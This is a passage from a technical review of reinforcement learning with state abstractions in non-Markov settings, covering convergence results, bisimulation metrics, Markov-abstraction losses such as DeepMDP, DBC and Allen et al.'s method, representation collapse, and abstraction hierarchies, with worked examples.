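Young and Sutton attribute both failures to the agent fitting its values to the states its current policy visits, but choosing actions by comparing those values with the values of states it rarely or never visits. Exact returns produce the same behaviour, so bootstrapping is not the cause.

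Geoffrey Gordon found in 1996 that Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next, can oscillate indefinitely. He later proved that its weights stay within a bounded region, but the proof doesn't establish how good the policies in that region are. Young and Sutton's second example shows that they are not guaranteed to be good.

### TD(0) and Monte Carlo estimates

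TD(0) happened to be correct in the two-state problem, but it can be wrong even when evaluating a fixed policy. Singh and colleagues show this with an evaluation problem with six ground states and five observations. Two of the observations lead, with no immediate reward, to a third observation that covers two ground states. The agent reliably receives a reward of 2 on the next step if it arrived from the first observation, but not if it arrived from the second.

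For example, suppose that the second route always gives a reward of 0, the two routes are equally common, the episode ends after the last reward and γ = 0.9. The average reward after the shared observation is 1, so TD(0) gives that observation a value of 1 and both earlier observations a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Monte Carlo evaluation follows each route to its end and correctly gives the earlier observation a value of 1.8 on the first route and 0 on the second.

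More data would not help TD(0), because its pooled estimate for the shared observation loses the connection between where the agent came from and what it receives. TD(λ) keeps part of that connection. In this example, its estimates are 0.9(1 + λ) and 0.9(1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 gives 1.35 and 0.45. Any λ above 0 puts the two values in the right order, but they are exact only at λ = 1. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues call the difference between estimates made with different values of λ the lambda discrepancy, and use it as a sign that a state is not Markov.

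Peshkin and colleagues consider Monte Carlo methods a reasonable choice for partially observable problems because it is often impossible to satisfy the Bellman equation in such problems. But greedy improvement can fail even when evaluation is accurate. In Young and Sutton's examples, an agent that learns from complete returns can still oscillate or settle on the worst policy.

*Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) goes further and argues that the average defined by Singh and colleagues is the wrong value for choosing actions. Its example is a corridor whose cells all look the same. Suppose the corridor has ten cells, each step into a cell gives a reward of −1, and leaving at the far end gives a reward of 10. Without discounting, an agent that walks the whole corridor gets a total reward of 0, but it could get 1 by turning away at the entrance.

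An agent that always walks through the corridor has a remaining return of 1 in the first cell, 2 in the second, and so on up to 10 in the last, for an average of 5.5. A look-ahead from the entrance that uses this average predicts −1 + 5.5 = 4.5 for walking in, so the agent makes the wrong choice. The average is accurate over the agent's time in the corridor, but an agent that enters always arrives at the first cell. Using that cell's value gives the correct prediction, −1 + 1 = 0.

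### Convergence theorems of 2025 and 2026

The 1994 theorems apply to tables that store values for single observations. Modern agents often use a recurrent network or a stack of frames, and many add a bonus for keeping the policy random. Researchers have recently extended the convergence results to idealised versions of these methods.

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, study a table over agent states of this kind. They add a regularizer, a term that penalises some policies and so discourages the agent from committing fully to one action. The most common choice rewards randomness, and it replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with the smoother quantity

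τ log Σₐ exp(Q(z, a)/τ).

The temperature τ controls the smoothing, and as it falls, the expression approaches the ordinary maximum. The resulting policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(z, a)/τ), so it is stochastic, which can be an advantage, as in the two-state problem.

Sinha and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges with probability 1 if the behaviour policy is fixed, the environment and the agent state together settle into a long-run distribution, and the agent tries every action in every agent state infinitely often. The step sizes must also shrink slowly enough for learning to continue but fast enough for the noise to die out. The algorithm then converges to the solution of a regularized effective MDP with weights from the behaviour policy. They prove a matching result for periodic policies.

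They test the theorem on a POMDP with four ground states, numbered 0 to 3, and two observations. The first observation covers states 0 and 3, and the second covers 1 and 2. Over 25 runs of 100,000 steps each, the learned values approached the predicted ones. We can also use their transition probabilities to calculate how the weights depend on exploration. Under their behaviour policy, the agent is in state 1 about 66% of the time when it receives the second observation. If we swap the probabilities of the two actions, this falls to about 53%.

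The first observation covers states 0 and 3, where the immediate rewards favour different actions. Half of all runs start in state 3, but once the environment leaves that state, it never returns. State 3 therefore has no weight in the limit, and the learned values for the first observation describe only state 0, even when the agent meets every condition of the theorem.

Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Adaptive Agent Design*, drop the assumption of a hidden Markov environment and let the next observation depend on the entire past in any way. They prove that Q-learning with the smoothed maximum still converges with probability 1 if the behaviour policy, the agent's state update and the environment together produce a process with stable long-run statistics in which every pair of agent state and action occurs.

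Their proof splits each update into three parts: the update that the averaged model would make, ordinary sampling noise, and an error that arises because the real environment depends on history that the agent's state omits. This last error can be large after any particular history. But the averaged model is by definition the long-run average over histories, so the errors cancel over time and the estimates follow the averaged model. Because of this cancellation, the algorithm converges but cannot learn what distinguishes one history from another.

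Many learners approximate values instead of keeping a separate table entry for every state. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, studies linear function approximation, in which the agent estimates values as a weighted sum of fixed features. He proves that TD(0) with a fixed policy converges if the features are bounded and not redundant, the process has stable long-run averages, and the influence of the past fades fast enough. The limit again solves the averaged model, which he calls the stationary regime MDP, but is restricted to value functions the features can express.

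Kara also shows that the limit differs from the policy's value in the averaged model by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any weighting of the features could achieve. At γ = 0.9, the factor is ten. Both errors are root-mean-square averages over the long-run distribution. But the averaged model may itself be wrong. In the numerical version of the six-state example, a table can express the averaged model's values exactly, so the bound is zero, yet TD(0) differs from the true values by 0.9 on both routes. Kara notes that the difference from the true value requires a separate analysis, and supplies one for POMDPs in which the agent remembers a finite window of observations.

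For Q-learning with linear features, convergence can fail, as it can with a Markov state. The greedy policy inside the update may favour different states from the behaviour policy, and the combined operation of updating and fitting the features is then no longer guaranteed to be a contraction. Kara lists three exceptions:

- The features express the averaged model's rewards and transitions exactly.
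- The behaviour policy covers the features well enough compared with any greedy policy, after discounting.
- Each feature marks one cell of a partition of the states and actions.

A table over abstract states belongs to the third case, so Q-learning on a state abstraction does converge under his conditions.

### Converging to a poor policy

None of these theorems guarantees a good policy. Sinha and colleagues say that their algorithm may not find the best policy for its agent state, and that the result depends heavily on how the agent explores.

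Velicheti and colleagues separate two sources of loss. The first is the temperature τ, which reduces value within the averaged model by at most τ log|𝒜|/(1 − γ), where |𝒜| is the number of actions. The designer can reduce this loss by lowering τ. The second is the agent state itself. The agent can do no better than the best policy its state allows, and it optimises for an averaged model that comes from the behaviour policy, not for the real environment. They argue that bounding this second loss requires further assumptions about the environment. In a POMDP, one helpful assumption is that errors in the agent's estimate of the hidden state die out over time.

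The two-state problem shows how the temperature and the behaviour policy interact, although none of these papers works through the case. Suppose again that the agent learns the limiting values and adopts the resulting policy, then repeats the process. The new probability of A is

p_new = 1/(1 + exp(−2(1 − 2p)R/τ)).

With R = 1 and τ = 2, an agent that starts at p = 0.9 moves to 0.31, then 0.59, then 0.45, and eventually reaches 0.5, the best memoryless policy. With τ = 0.5, it ends up alternating between about 0.02 and 0.98. The oscillation persists only when τ < R.

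Strong regularization therefore stops the oscillation here, but the two-state problem is a favourable case because its best memoryless policy is an even mixture of the two actions. At τ = 1, with two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss caused by the temperature is about 6.9, which is large compared with the optimal value of 10. In a problem that required a nearly deterministic policy, the added randomness could lose much of that value.

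Better exploration doesn't always help either. Eberhard and colleagues describe an environment in which the right memoryless policy exists, but the abstraction merges states c and d, and no single value for the merged state leads to that policy. From state a, the agent should enter c rather than go to b, which is worth 0, so the merged state needs a value above 0. From b, the agent should take an exit worth 0 rather than enter d, so the merged state needs a value below 0. Changing the behaviour policy only changes how c and d are weighted in the merged value, so it can't satisfy both conditions.

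Eberhard and colleagues therefore prove convergence and optimality separately. Their variant of Q-learning keeps to one action rule for as long as the observation stays the same, and its values converge under standard conditions on exploration, step sizes and the end of episodes. To prove that the greedy policy is optimal among memoryless policies, they need a further condition, which they call rewire-robustness. It requires the best memoryless policy to stay the same if we change which of the possible entry states the agent uses for each merged group.

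### How hard it is to find the best memoryless policy

An algorithm could skip learning values and search directly for the best memoryless policy. With k abstract states and two actions, there are 2ᵏ deterministic policies, or more than a billion for k = 30. An MDP with the same number of states has as many, but the Bellman equation makes it possible to find the best one without checking them all. But when the abstract state is non-Markov, changing the action at one abstract state can change the weights at another and reverse the best choice there.

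In 1994, Michael Littman proved that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard (cited in Peshkin et al.). A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also yield fast algorithms for a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm. The result holds even if the agent has a complete model of the environment, so the difficulty doesn't come from learning. The best deterministic memoryless policy may also perform badly. In an example from Kaelbling (1996), an agent trying to reach a printer takes infinitely many steps on average under any such policy.

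The difficulty remains when policies can be random. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) considers "blind" controllers, which ignore their observations, as an agent with the constant abstraction must. The best deterministic blind controller without memory is easy to find, because there is only one candidate per action. Finding the best stochastic one is NP-hard, and proving that the corresponding yes-or-no problem is in NP would settle long-standing open problems in computer science.

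*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) describes a similar situation for an agent trying to reach a target. Deciding whether a memoryless policy can reach the target with at least a given probability is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Limiting memory can still make a problem easier. No algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent with unlimited memory can bring its chance of success arbitrarily close to 1, but the question is NP-complete for an agent with a small fixed amount of memory.

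These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are easier. Peshkin and colleagues report that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable problems. They also cite experiments by John Loch and Satinder Singh in which Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that relies less on bootstrapping as λ increases, often performed very well.

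## The case for making the learned state Markov

The failures in the previous section occurred because the abstract state omitted information that affects the future. The most direct remedy is to train the encoder to output a Markov state. If this succeeds, the standard theory applies again, with the abstract state z in place of the ground state. The agent doesn't have to track beliefs, and the designer can change the learning algorithm without losing the theory's guarantees, because they depend on the state being Markov.

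A Markov state also makes recorded data more useful. Without one, we can still estimate the value of a new policy from an older policy's data by importance sampling, which reweights each complete episode by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy. But Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that these weights can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. If the old policy chose between two actions by coin toss, only about one 20-step episode in a million would follow a given deterministic policy throughout. With a Markov state, we can combine steps from different episodes, so the data need only cover the states and actions that the new policy visits.

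### Merging only states that behave alike

A Markov abstract state may still not support the best policy in the ground MDP. Allen and colleagues also use a variant of the four-state example in which a coin toss decides whether a₁ leads to s₁ or s₂, so the merged state B is Markov. If the agent receives a reward of 1 each time a₀ takes it from s₂ to s₃, and γ = 0.9, an agent that sees only B does best by taking a₀ there, and its expected return from A is 2.37. An agent that could tell s₁ from s₂ would take a₁ again whenever it was in s₁, and its expected return would be 3.10.

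Model-irrelevance, or bisimulation, rules out this loss. In symbols, an abstraction of this kind merges s₁ and s₂ only if, for every action a and every abstract state z′,

r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a)

Σ_{s′ in z′} P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ_{s′ in z′} P(s′ | s₂, a).

The definition is recursive because its second condition refers to the abstract states that the abstraction itself creates. States merged together therefore give the same rewards at every step, for any sequence of actions. They also have the same optimal values, and an optimal policy for the abstract MDP is also optimal in the ground MDP.

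The conditions also help when the agent estimates values by regression. Jiang and Xie describe fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits a function to the immediate reward plus the discounted value from its last estimate. It can diverge even with unlimited data and a set of candidate functions that contains the right answer, because the set may not contain the intermediate targets. Bellman completeness requires that one Bellman update of any candidate give another candidate. A model-irrelevance abstraction satisfies this for functions that are constant within each abstract state, provided that the policy also depends only on z. The ground states in z then have the same reward and the same chance of reaching each z′, so their targets are equal. Adding candidate functions is not a reliable substitute for such an abstraction, since a larger set can violate completeness more than a smaller one.

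Exact equality is too strict for continuous states, where a tiny difference in reward would keep two states apart. Researchers therefore use a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave. Up to a constant factor, the version in Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, is

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [ |r(s₁, a) − r(s₂, a)| + γ W(P(· | s₁, a), P(· | s₂, a)) ].

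W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions over next states. It is the smallest possible total, over all ways of moving probability to turn one distribution into the other, of each amount moved times d between the two states.

In the three-state MDP from the first section, good and bad differ by 1 in reward and both lead to start, so the distance between them is 1. Their optimal values also differ by 1. In general, the difference in optimal value can't exceed the distance, but it can be much smaller. For example, the distance between start and good is 8.2, while their optimal values differ by only 0.62. From good, rewards arrive on the first, third and fifth steps, and from start they arrive on the second, fourth and sixth. The metric adds up the size of the difference at each step, so a gain on one step doesn't offset a loss on the next.

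### Turning the conditions into losses

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, train an encoder φ together with a model of the abstract states, which predicts the reward and the distribution of the next abstract state. The two losses measure how far the model is from meeting the two conditions:

L_R = |r(s, a) − r̄(φ(s), a)|

L_P = W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)).

Here r̄ and P̄ belong to the model, and φP is the distribution that results from sampling a real next state and encoding it. If L_R and L_P now stand for the largest losses over all states and actions, the value of a policy in the model differs from its true value by at most

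(L_R + γ K L_P)/(1 − γ),

where K limits how sharply the policy's values in the model can change between nearby abstract states. Gelada and colleagues also prove that if both losses are zero everywhere, states with different values under such a policy can't share an abstract state.

In practice, a network minimises its average loss on the data it has, and its largest loss may occur outside that data. Gelada and colleagues therefore prove a similar bound for the average loss, but only when the average is taken over the states and actions that a given policy visits. In their experiments, the method recovered the simple structure behind complex observations in an artificial environment. It also improved performance on Atari games when they added it to an agent that learns values directly.

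Zhang and colleagues turn the metric itself into a loss. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains the encoder so that the distance between two abstract states matches an estimate of the bisimulation distance:

J(φ) = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂(· | zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | zⱼ, aⱼ)) )².

After each action, the algorithm stores the transition, draws a batch of past transitions and pairs each with another from a shuffled copy of the batch. It then updates the policy, the encoder and the transition model P̂ in turn. When it updates the encoder, it treats the encodings inside W₂ as fixed.

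Two shortcuts make this practical. P̂ predicts Gaussian distributions, for which W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, has a simple formula. The loss also uses the actions the agent took instead of searching for the action that separates the two states most. Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots with natural videos in the background and on a highway driving task in changing weather and light. They found it more robust to these distractions than methods that reconstruct the image or learn by contrasting observations.

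### How a representation collapses

DeepMDP and DBC both use the reward, which marks valuable states and also helps keep the encoder from settling on the constant abstraction. An encoder trained only to make the next abstract state predictable could settle on that abstraction because it makes the prediction trivial. Allen and colleagues point out that this can easily happen because the encoder produces both the input and the target of the prediction.

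Collapse can also be partial. In the three-state MDP, merging good with bad does not make the next abstract state any harder to predict, because both lead to start and differ only in reward.

A reward loss prevents collapse only if rewards vary. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) notes that rewards in many real tasks are mostly zero or nearly constant. If every reward in the data is zero, a constant encoder makes every term of the DBC loss zero and also satisfies both DeepMDP losses.

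Two papers from 2026 measure collapse in models that predict their own latent states, meaning the encoder's outputs. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* reports results on four tasks for a model trained without the regularizer that normally keeps its latent states spread out. Prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about two millionths. But the share of episodes in which a planner reached its goal also fell, from 92% to 2%, 88% to 40%, 55.6% to 18%, and 74% to 48%. Most of these figures come from a single run of 50 episodes, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but success fell on every task.

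*SJEPA* (2026) also measures the total variance of the latent states. Without its regularizer, prediction error fell from about 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁷, but the variance fell by a larger factor, from 2.4 to 0.0007. Relative to that variance, the collapsed model's error was, if anything, larger. A low prediction error is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much the latent states vary.

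*VPFlow* (2026) lists the usual defences. Some methods compute the prediction target with a separate encoder, often a slowly updated copy of the main one. Others block the gradient through the target, so training can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. Still others add an explicit regularizer.

These defences prevent total collapse, but they don't ensure the encoder keeps what matters for reward. According to *R2R2* (2026), the best k-dimensional representation for this kind of self-prediction spans the top k right eigenvectors of the policy's transition matrix. For the policy that always goes left in the three-state MDP, the eigenvalues are 1, −1 and 0, and only the eigenvector for 0 separates good from bad. So if we rank eigenvalues by absolute size, a two-dimensional representation drops the distinction that determines the reward.

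Another option is to predict raw observations as well as latent states. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) reports that the combination beat versions without either kind of prediction on three simulated tasks: a trotting dog, a walking humanoid and a walking quadruped. But these tasks were chosen for closer analysis because the combination had won on them, so they don't show how often it wins.

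### Allen and colleagues' theorem

Allen and colleagues prove that an abstraction is Markov if two conditions hold at every time step, for every policy that depends only on the abstract state. Neither condition requires rewards or a model that predicts the next state.

The inverse-model condition concerns the probability that the agent took action a, given the states before and after it. This probability must be the same whether we know the ground states or only the abstract ones:

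I(a | z′, z) = I(a | s′, s) for every s in z and s′ in z′.

The density-ratio condition concerns how much more likely a next state becomes once we know the current abstract state:

P(z′ | z)/P(z′) = P(s′ | z)/P(s′) for every s′ in z′.

Each condition removes one way history could reveal the hidden ground state. Suppose the agent has just arrived in z′. The density-ratio condition ensures that remembering the previous abstract state does not change the probabilities of the ground states in z′. The inverse-model condition ensures that remembering the last action doesn't change them either, because that action was equally likely whichever of those ground states it led to. One step of history therefore adds no information about the ground state. The results described earlier then imply that longer histories add none either, and that the abstract transitions and rewards are Markov.

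The original four-state example shows why the inverse-model condition is not enough. The agent enters or stays in B only by taking a₁ and leaves it only by taking a₀, so two consecutive abstract states always determine the action, just as the ground states would. The condition therefore holds for every policy, even though B is not Markov.

This abstraction violates the density-ratio condition. If the agent chooses its actions by coin toss, it spends a quarter of its time in each ground state in the long run. It is in B half the time overall and half the time on the step after A, so the ratio for B is 1. But on the step after A, it is in s₁ half the time and never in s₂, so the ratios for these two ground states are 2 and 0.

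Allen and colleagues also prove that when the inverse-model condition holds, a Markov abstraction must satisfy the density-ratio condition. The inverse-model condition isn't necessary, however, so a Markov abstraction can still fail their test.

### The losses and the training loop

To apply the theorem, Allen and colleagues train two small networks along with the encoder. The network f guesses the action from two consecutive abstract states, and g guesses whether two abstract states were really consecutive. For N transitions, the losses are

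L_Inv = −(1/N) Σᵢ log f(aᵢ | φ(sᵢ′), φ(sᵢ))

L_Ratio = −(1/2N) Σᵢ log g(yᵢ | φ(sᵢ′), φ(sᵢ)),

where yᵢ is 1 for a real pair and 0 for a false one, and the second sum runs over N pairs of each kind. A classifier that separates real pairs from false ones implicitly estimates the density ratio, which is why the second loss corresponds to the second condition. An optional third loss,

L_Smooth = max(0, ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ − d₀)²,

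penalises consecutive abstract states that are more than d₀ apart. The encoder minimises a weighted sum of the three. The training loop has five steps:

1. The agent collects transitions (s, a, s′), for example by acting at random.
2. The encoder maps s and s′ to abstract states.
3. The network f predicts the action that connects them.
4. The algorithm shuffles the next states to create false pairs, and g tries to tell them from the real ones.
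5. A gradient step updates the encoder, f and g together, and the loop repeats.

A constant encoder scores badly on this objective because f and g could do no better than chance. With four equally likely actions, L_Inv would stay at log 4 (about 1.39) and L_Ratio at log 2 (about 0.69). The objective therefore discourages collapse without using rewards or predicting images.

The inverse loss is most useful while the agent still explores. If the agent follows a fixed deterministic policy, the current abstract state determines the action, so f can predict it without learning anything about the next state.

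### Results in the gridworld and in continuous control

The first experiment uses a 6×6 grid in which the agent sees a noisy image of its position. Allen and colleagues trained each encoder on random moves without rewards and then froze it. A deep Q-learning agent used the encoder's output to find a goal cell, losing 1 point per step until it got there. Over 300 random seeds, agents with encoders trained on the Markov objective learned as well as agents given their true coordinates, and better than agents with encoders trained to reconstruct or predict images. With ten times as much pretraining, the image-prediction encoder caught up, as we would expect, since a state that predicts every observation is also Markov.

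However, the inverse loss did just as well without the ratio loss. Allen and colleagues respond that there is no reason to expect this in other domains, and they cite the four-state example. The inverse loss doesn't guarantee success even in this gridworld. Suppose an encoder merged the second column with the fifth and kept all other information about position. These two columns have no neighbouring column in common, so each move would still reveal its action, and the inverse loss could be as low as with the true coordinates. But a move to the right from the merged column could lead to the third column or the sixth, and the agent's previous position would help to predict which. The learned encoders still kept all the grid positions distinct, which must be partly due to how the network trains and not only to its loss. The experiment therefore supports the practical method more strongly than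 the need for both conditions.

The second experiment uses six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which the agent controls simulated robots from images. The baseline, RAD, trains a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), on randomly cropped or shifted images. Allen and colleagues added their objective, first for pretraining on random experience and then alongside the usual training. Over ten seeds per task, their method learned faster than RAD on four tasks and slower on one. Final performance was usually the same, though better on one task and worse on another.

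Allen and colleagues suspect that learning was slower on Cheetah, a running robot, because the early data covered too little of the state space, so the representation had to change once the agent reached new states. They also tuned the weights of their inverse and smoothness losses for each task but left nearly all of RAD's settings unchanged, which may account for some of their method's advantage. The results are learning curves, so they don't show how close to Markov the learned states were.

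Another gridworld experiment shows that the Markov property is not enough for fast learning. Allen and colleagues gave one agent its true coordinates and another the same coordinates with the positions relabelled, so that neighbouring cells no longer had similar values. Both states were Markov and contained the same information, but the second agent learned much more slowly, which is why the method includes a smoothness loss.

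### A large test under distraction

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test of bisimulation losses. It compares DeepMDP and plain SAC with five methods that learn a behavioural metric, including DBC. The study covers 370 combinations of task and distraction, with distractions ranging from random numbers added to the robot's sensor readings to photographs and videos behind the robot.

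Luo and colleagues found that DBC consistently performed worst, while DeepMDP and SAC were strong baselines. SimSR, a later metric method, did best on tasks with sensor readings, and another, RAP, did best on most image tasks. But they ran RAP with its published settings, which almost switch off its metric learning. They also found that greyscale video backgrounds, the standard distraction in earlier work, made the tasks little harder for SAC and DeepMDP than clean backgrounds did. Success with such videos is therefore weak evidence that a method filters out distraction.

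Two other ingredients explain most of SimSR's success: a loss for predicting the next latent state, and normalisation, which keeps the encoder's output on a fixed scale. Luo and colleagues added LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, to the other methods and reran six of the sensor-reading tasks. The table shows the average reward per episode, out of 1,000, on the three hardest tasks before and after adding LayerNorm.

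| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, run | 234 → 484 | 381 → 891 | 220 → 291 | 847 → 833 |
| Finger, turn (hard) | 178 → 496 | 168 → 926 | 98 → 96 | 885 → 917 |
| Hopper, hop | 0 → 12 | 31 → 195 | 0 → 6 | 234 → 207 |

With LayerNorm, DeepMDP performed about as well as SimSR, which already had its own normalisation.

To isolate the metric loss, Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder that had no influence on the agent's behaviour. They scored each encoder by its denoising factor,

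(D_random − D_same)/(D_random + D_same),

where D_same is the average distance between encodings of the same task state with different distractions, and D_random is the average distance between encodings of randomly chosen observations. A perfect encoder scores 1. Encoders that used only a metric loss removed some of the noise, but less than encoders that learned to predict their own next latent state. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement.

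These results favour learning a Markov state by prediction, as DeepMDP does, over matching bisimulation distances. They come only from continuous control tasks, mostly locomotion, with SAC as the underlying algorithm. Luo and colleagues left out the image-reconstruction loss that Gelada and colleagues used on Atari, so their strong DeepMDP baseline differs slightly from the original.

A well-known theorem states that a model-irrelevance abstraction preserves the action values of every policy, but Luo and colleagues show that this fails for policies that react to irrelevant detail. Suppose two observations differ only in background colour, which persists to the next and final step. The policy then takes an action worth 1 if the background is red and an action worth 0 if it is blue. The two observations have the same optimal values, and the abstraction may merge them, but their values under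 this policy differ.

An agent that acts only on the abstract state can't follow such a policy, so the qualification matters mainly when the data come from another agent or a person. It also affects DBC, whose metric depends on the current policy. Even an optimal policy may use the background to choose between two equally good actions. If those actions have different immediate rewards, the metric separates observations that the encoder should merge.

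### Building a Markov state from histories

An encoder can't recover information missing from its input, so if the current observation isn't Markov, the abstraction has to use the history. *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* gives a way to learn a finite set of states that passes the paper's test, described earlier, of predicting raw observations and rewards. These states form an ordinary MDP, and a policy within ε of optimal in that MDP is also within ε of optimal in the original environment.

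Such a set of states doesn't always exist, but it does for a POMDP in which the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, because each belief state can serve as one abstract state. In the light-switch example, a robot that knows the light's initial setting needs only four states, one for each ground state.

The learner represents the abstraction as an automaton, a set of states with a rule that gives the next state after each action, observation and reward. It begins with a single provisional state and collects data on what follows it. If the data match those of an established state, the learner merges the two; otherwise, the provisional state becomes established and gains provisional successors. Meanwhile, RMax, a standard algorithm for MDPs, chooses actions in the established part of the automaton, and the agent acts at random elsewhere. RMax either finds a good policy or reaches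 provisional states often enough to extend the automaton.

The paper proves that, with high probability, the method finds a near-optimal policy within a bounded number of episodes. The bound depends on how much the states' predictions differ, because the learner needs a great deal of data to tell apart two states with nearly the same predictions. In a grid where the agent's position sometimes disappears from view, the method learned to track the position and behaved optimally after about 500,000 episodes. It also coped with the largest corridor task tested. But it performed poorly on four benchmark tasks whose states were hard to distinguish, and it did not converge on the larger versions of two of them.

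### Whether the Markov property demands too much

The main objection to learning a Markov state is that the state may have to include detail the task doesn't need. How much it includes depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues argue that contrastive methods train the encoder to capture every predictable feature of an image, whether or not it matters for reward. This criticism also applies to the ratio loss. If a video plays behind the robot, each frame normally follows the one before it, so an encoder that keeps track of the frame can more easily tell real pairs from shuffled ones. A bisimulation loss lets the encoder ignore the video, because the video never affects the reward.

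But bisimulation has a similar problem with actions. Suppose two rooms are identical except that pressing a harmful button loses 5 points in one and 6 in the other. No sensible agent would press the button, but bisimulation still treats the rooms as different states. Allen and colleagues consider bisimulation too strong for this reason. Comparing states only under the current policy avoids the problem, but they consider that too weak because the representation must change whenever the policy does.

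Detail that an agent doesn't need to carry out a policy may still help it find that policy. In the three-state MDP, a Markov state must separate good from bad because they give different rewards. The agent can carry out the best policy without that distinction, but it can't find that policy from the averaged model.

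## The case for preserving only optimal values or actions

An agent needs to choose good actions, and prediction is only a means to that end. Two ground states can lead to different futures of equal value, or can share a best action. Merging them may break the Markov property without reducing the agent's reward. On this view, the Markov property is sufficient for optimal behaviour but not necessary, and a designer who insists on it may keep distinctions that the agent never uses.

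Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, gives an example with four ground states and two abstract states, 0 and 1. The actions make no difference, so only the values matter. At γ = 0.9, abstract state 1 is worth 5.263. Abstract state 0 covers two ground states that behave differently:

- From the first, the agent earns 0.237. Half the time it moves to abstract state 1, and otherwise it moves to the second ground state.
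- From the second, the agent earns nothing and always moves to abstract state 1.

An agent that has just spent two steps in abstract state 0 must be in the second ground state, so it is certain to leave on the next step. History therefore improves its predictions, and the abstract state is not Markov. But the two ground states have the same value:

0.237 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 4.737 + 0.5 × 5.263) = 4.737

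0 + 0.9 × 5.263 = 4.737.

The small reward in the first state exactly makes up for the slower route to abstract state 1.

### Five levels of abstraction

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of abstraction, ordered by how much they preserve. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, restates the definitions and results. Each level in the table allows every merger of states that the levels above it allow, and usually more.

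| Abstraction | What merged ground states share | What Q-learning does |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Rewards and transitions between abstract states | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Qπ-irrelevance | The value of every action under every policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q*-irrelevance | The optimal value of every action | Converges to an optimal policy |
| a*-irrelevance | An optimal action and its value | May not converge unless the behaviour policy is fixed, but its greedy policy is optimal either way |
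| π*-irrelevance, or policy-irrelevance | An optimal action | Can converge to values whose greedy policy is suboptimal |

Planning follows the same pattern. Value iteration on the averaged model gives an optimal policy at the first four levels but can fail to at the last. At the second level, "every policy" must mean every policy that acts on the abstract state, for the reason Luo and colleagues gave.

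The two rooms with a harmful button from the previous section show how the third and fourth levels differ. Pressing the button loses 5 points in one room and 6 in the other, so Q*-irrelevance keeps the rooms separate. If the rooms have the same best action with the same value, a*-irrelevance lets us merge them. The learned value of pressing the button then depends on how often the agent presses it in each room, and may drift as the behaviour policy changes. But it always stays below the value of the best action, so the greedy policy does not change.

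Walsh and colleagues measure the reduction in states in a gridworld where each state has a location, given by two coordinates, plus a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter each take d values. One action changes the colour with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter with a fixed penalty. Their method keeps the colour and both coordinates under Q*-irrelevance, both coordinates under a*-irrelevance, and only one coordinate under policy-irrelevance. With d = 10, the full description has 100 states for each location, Q*-irrelevance leaves ten, and a*-irrelevance leaves one. Policy-irrelevance compresses the problem further, but planning with the compressed state gives a suboptimal policy.

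### When states share a best action but not its value

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give a small example of how policy-irrelevance fails. The agent makes two choices between actions A and B, without discounting. It begins in one of two starting states that behave alike, and its first choice takes it to one of two later states, which we can call high and low:

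| Ground state | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Earns 0, leads to high | Earns 1, leads to low |
| High | Earns 3, ends the episode | Earns 3, ends the episode |
| Low | Earns 0, ends the episode | Earns 1, ends the episode |

The best first choice is A, which gives a total of 3. Choosing B first gives at most 2. B is optimal in both high and low, so an agent can behave optimally by choosing A and then B, without needing to tell high from low.

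Now merge high and low, and let w be the weight of high in the merged state. The best action there is B, with a value of 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w. Both first choices lead to the merged state, so Q-learning arrives at

Q(start, A) = 0 + 1 + 2w

Q(start, B) = 1 + 1 + 2w.

B looks better by exactly 1 for every value of w, so changing the behaviour policy cannot correct the mistake. Once the agent always chooses B first, w falls to 0 and its estimate for B becomes 2, the true value, so nothing in its later experience contradicts what it has learned.

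The abstraction can express the optimal policy, but its pooled value doesn't show why A is the better choice. Complete returns would show this, because an agent that tosses a coin for both choices receives 3 on average after starting with A and 1.5 after starting with B. Walsh and colleagues therefore note that policy search, which compares whole policies by the returns they earn, may still work with such an abstraction.

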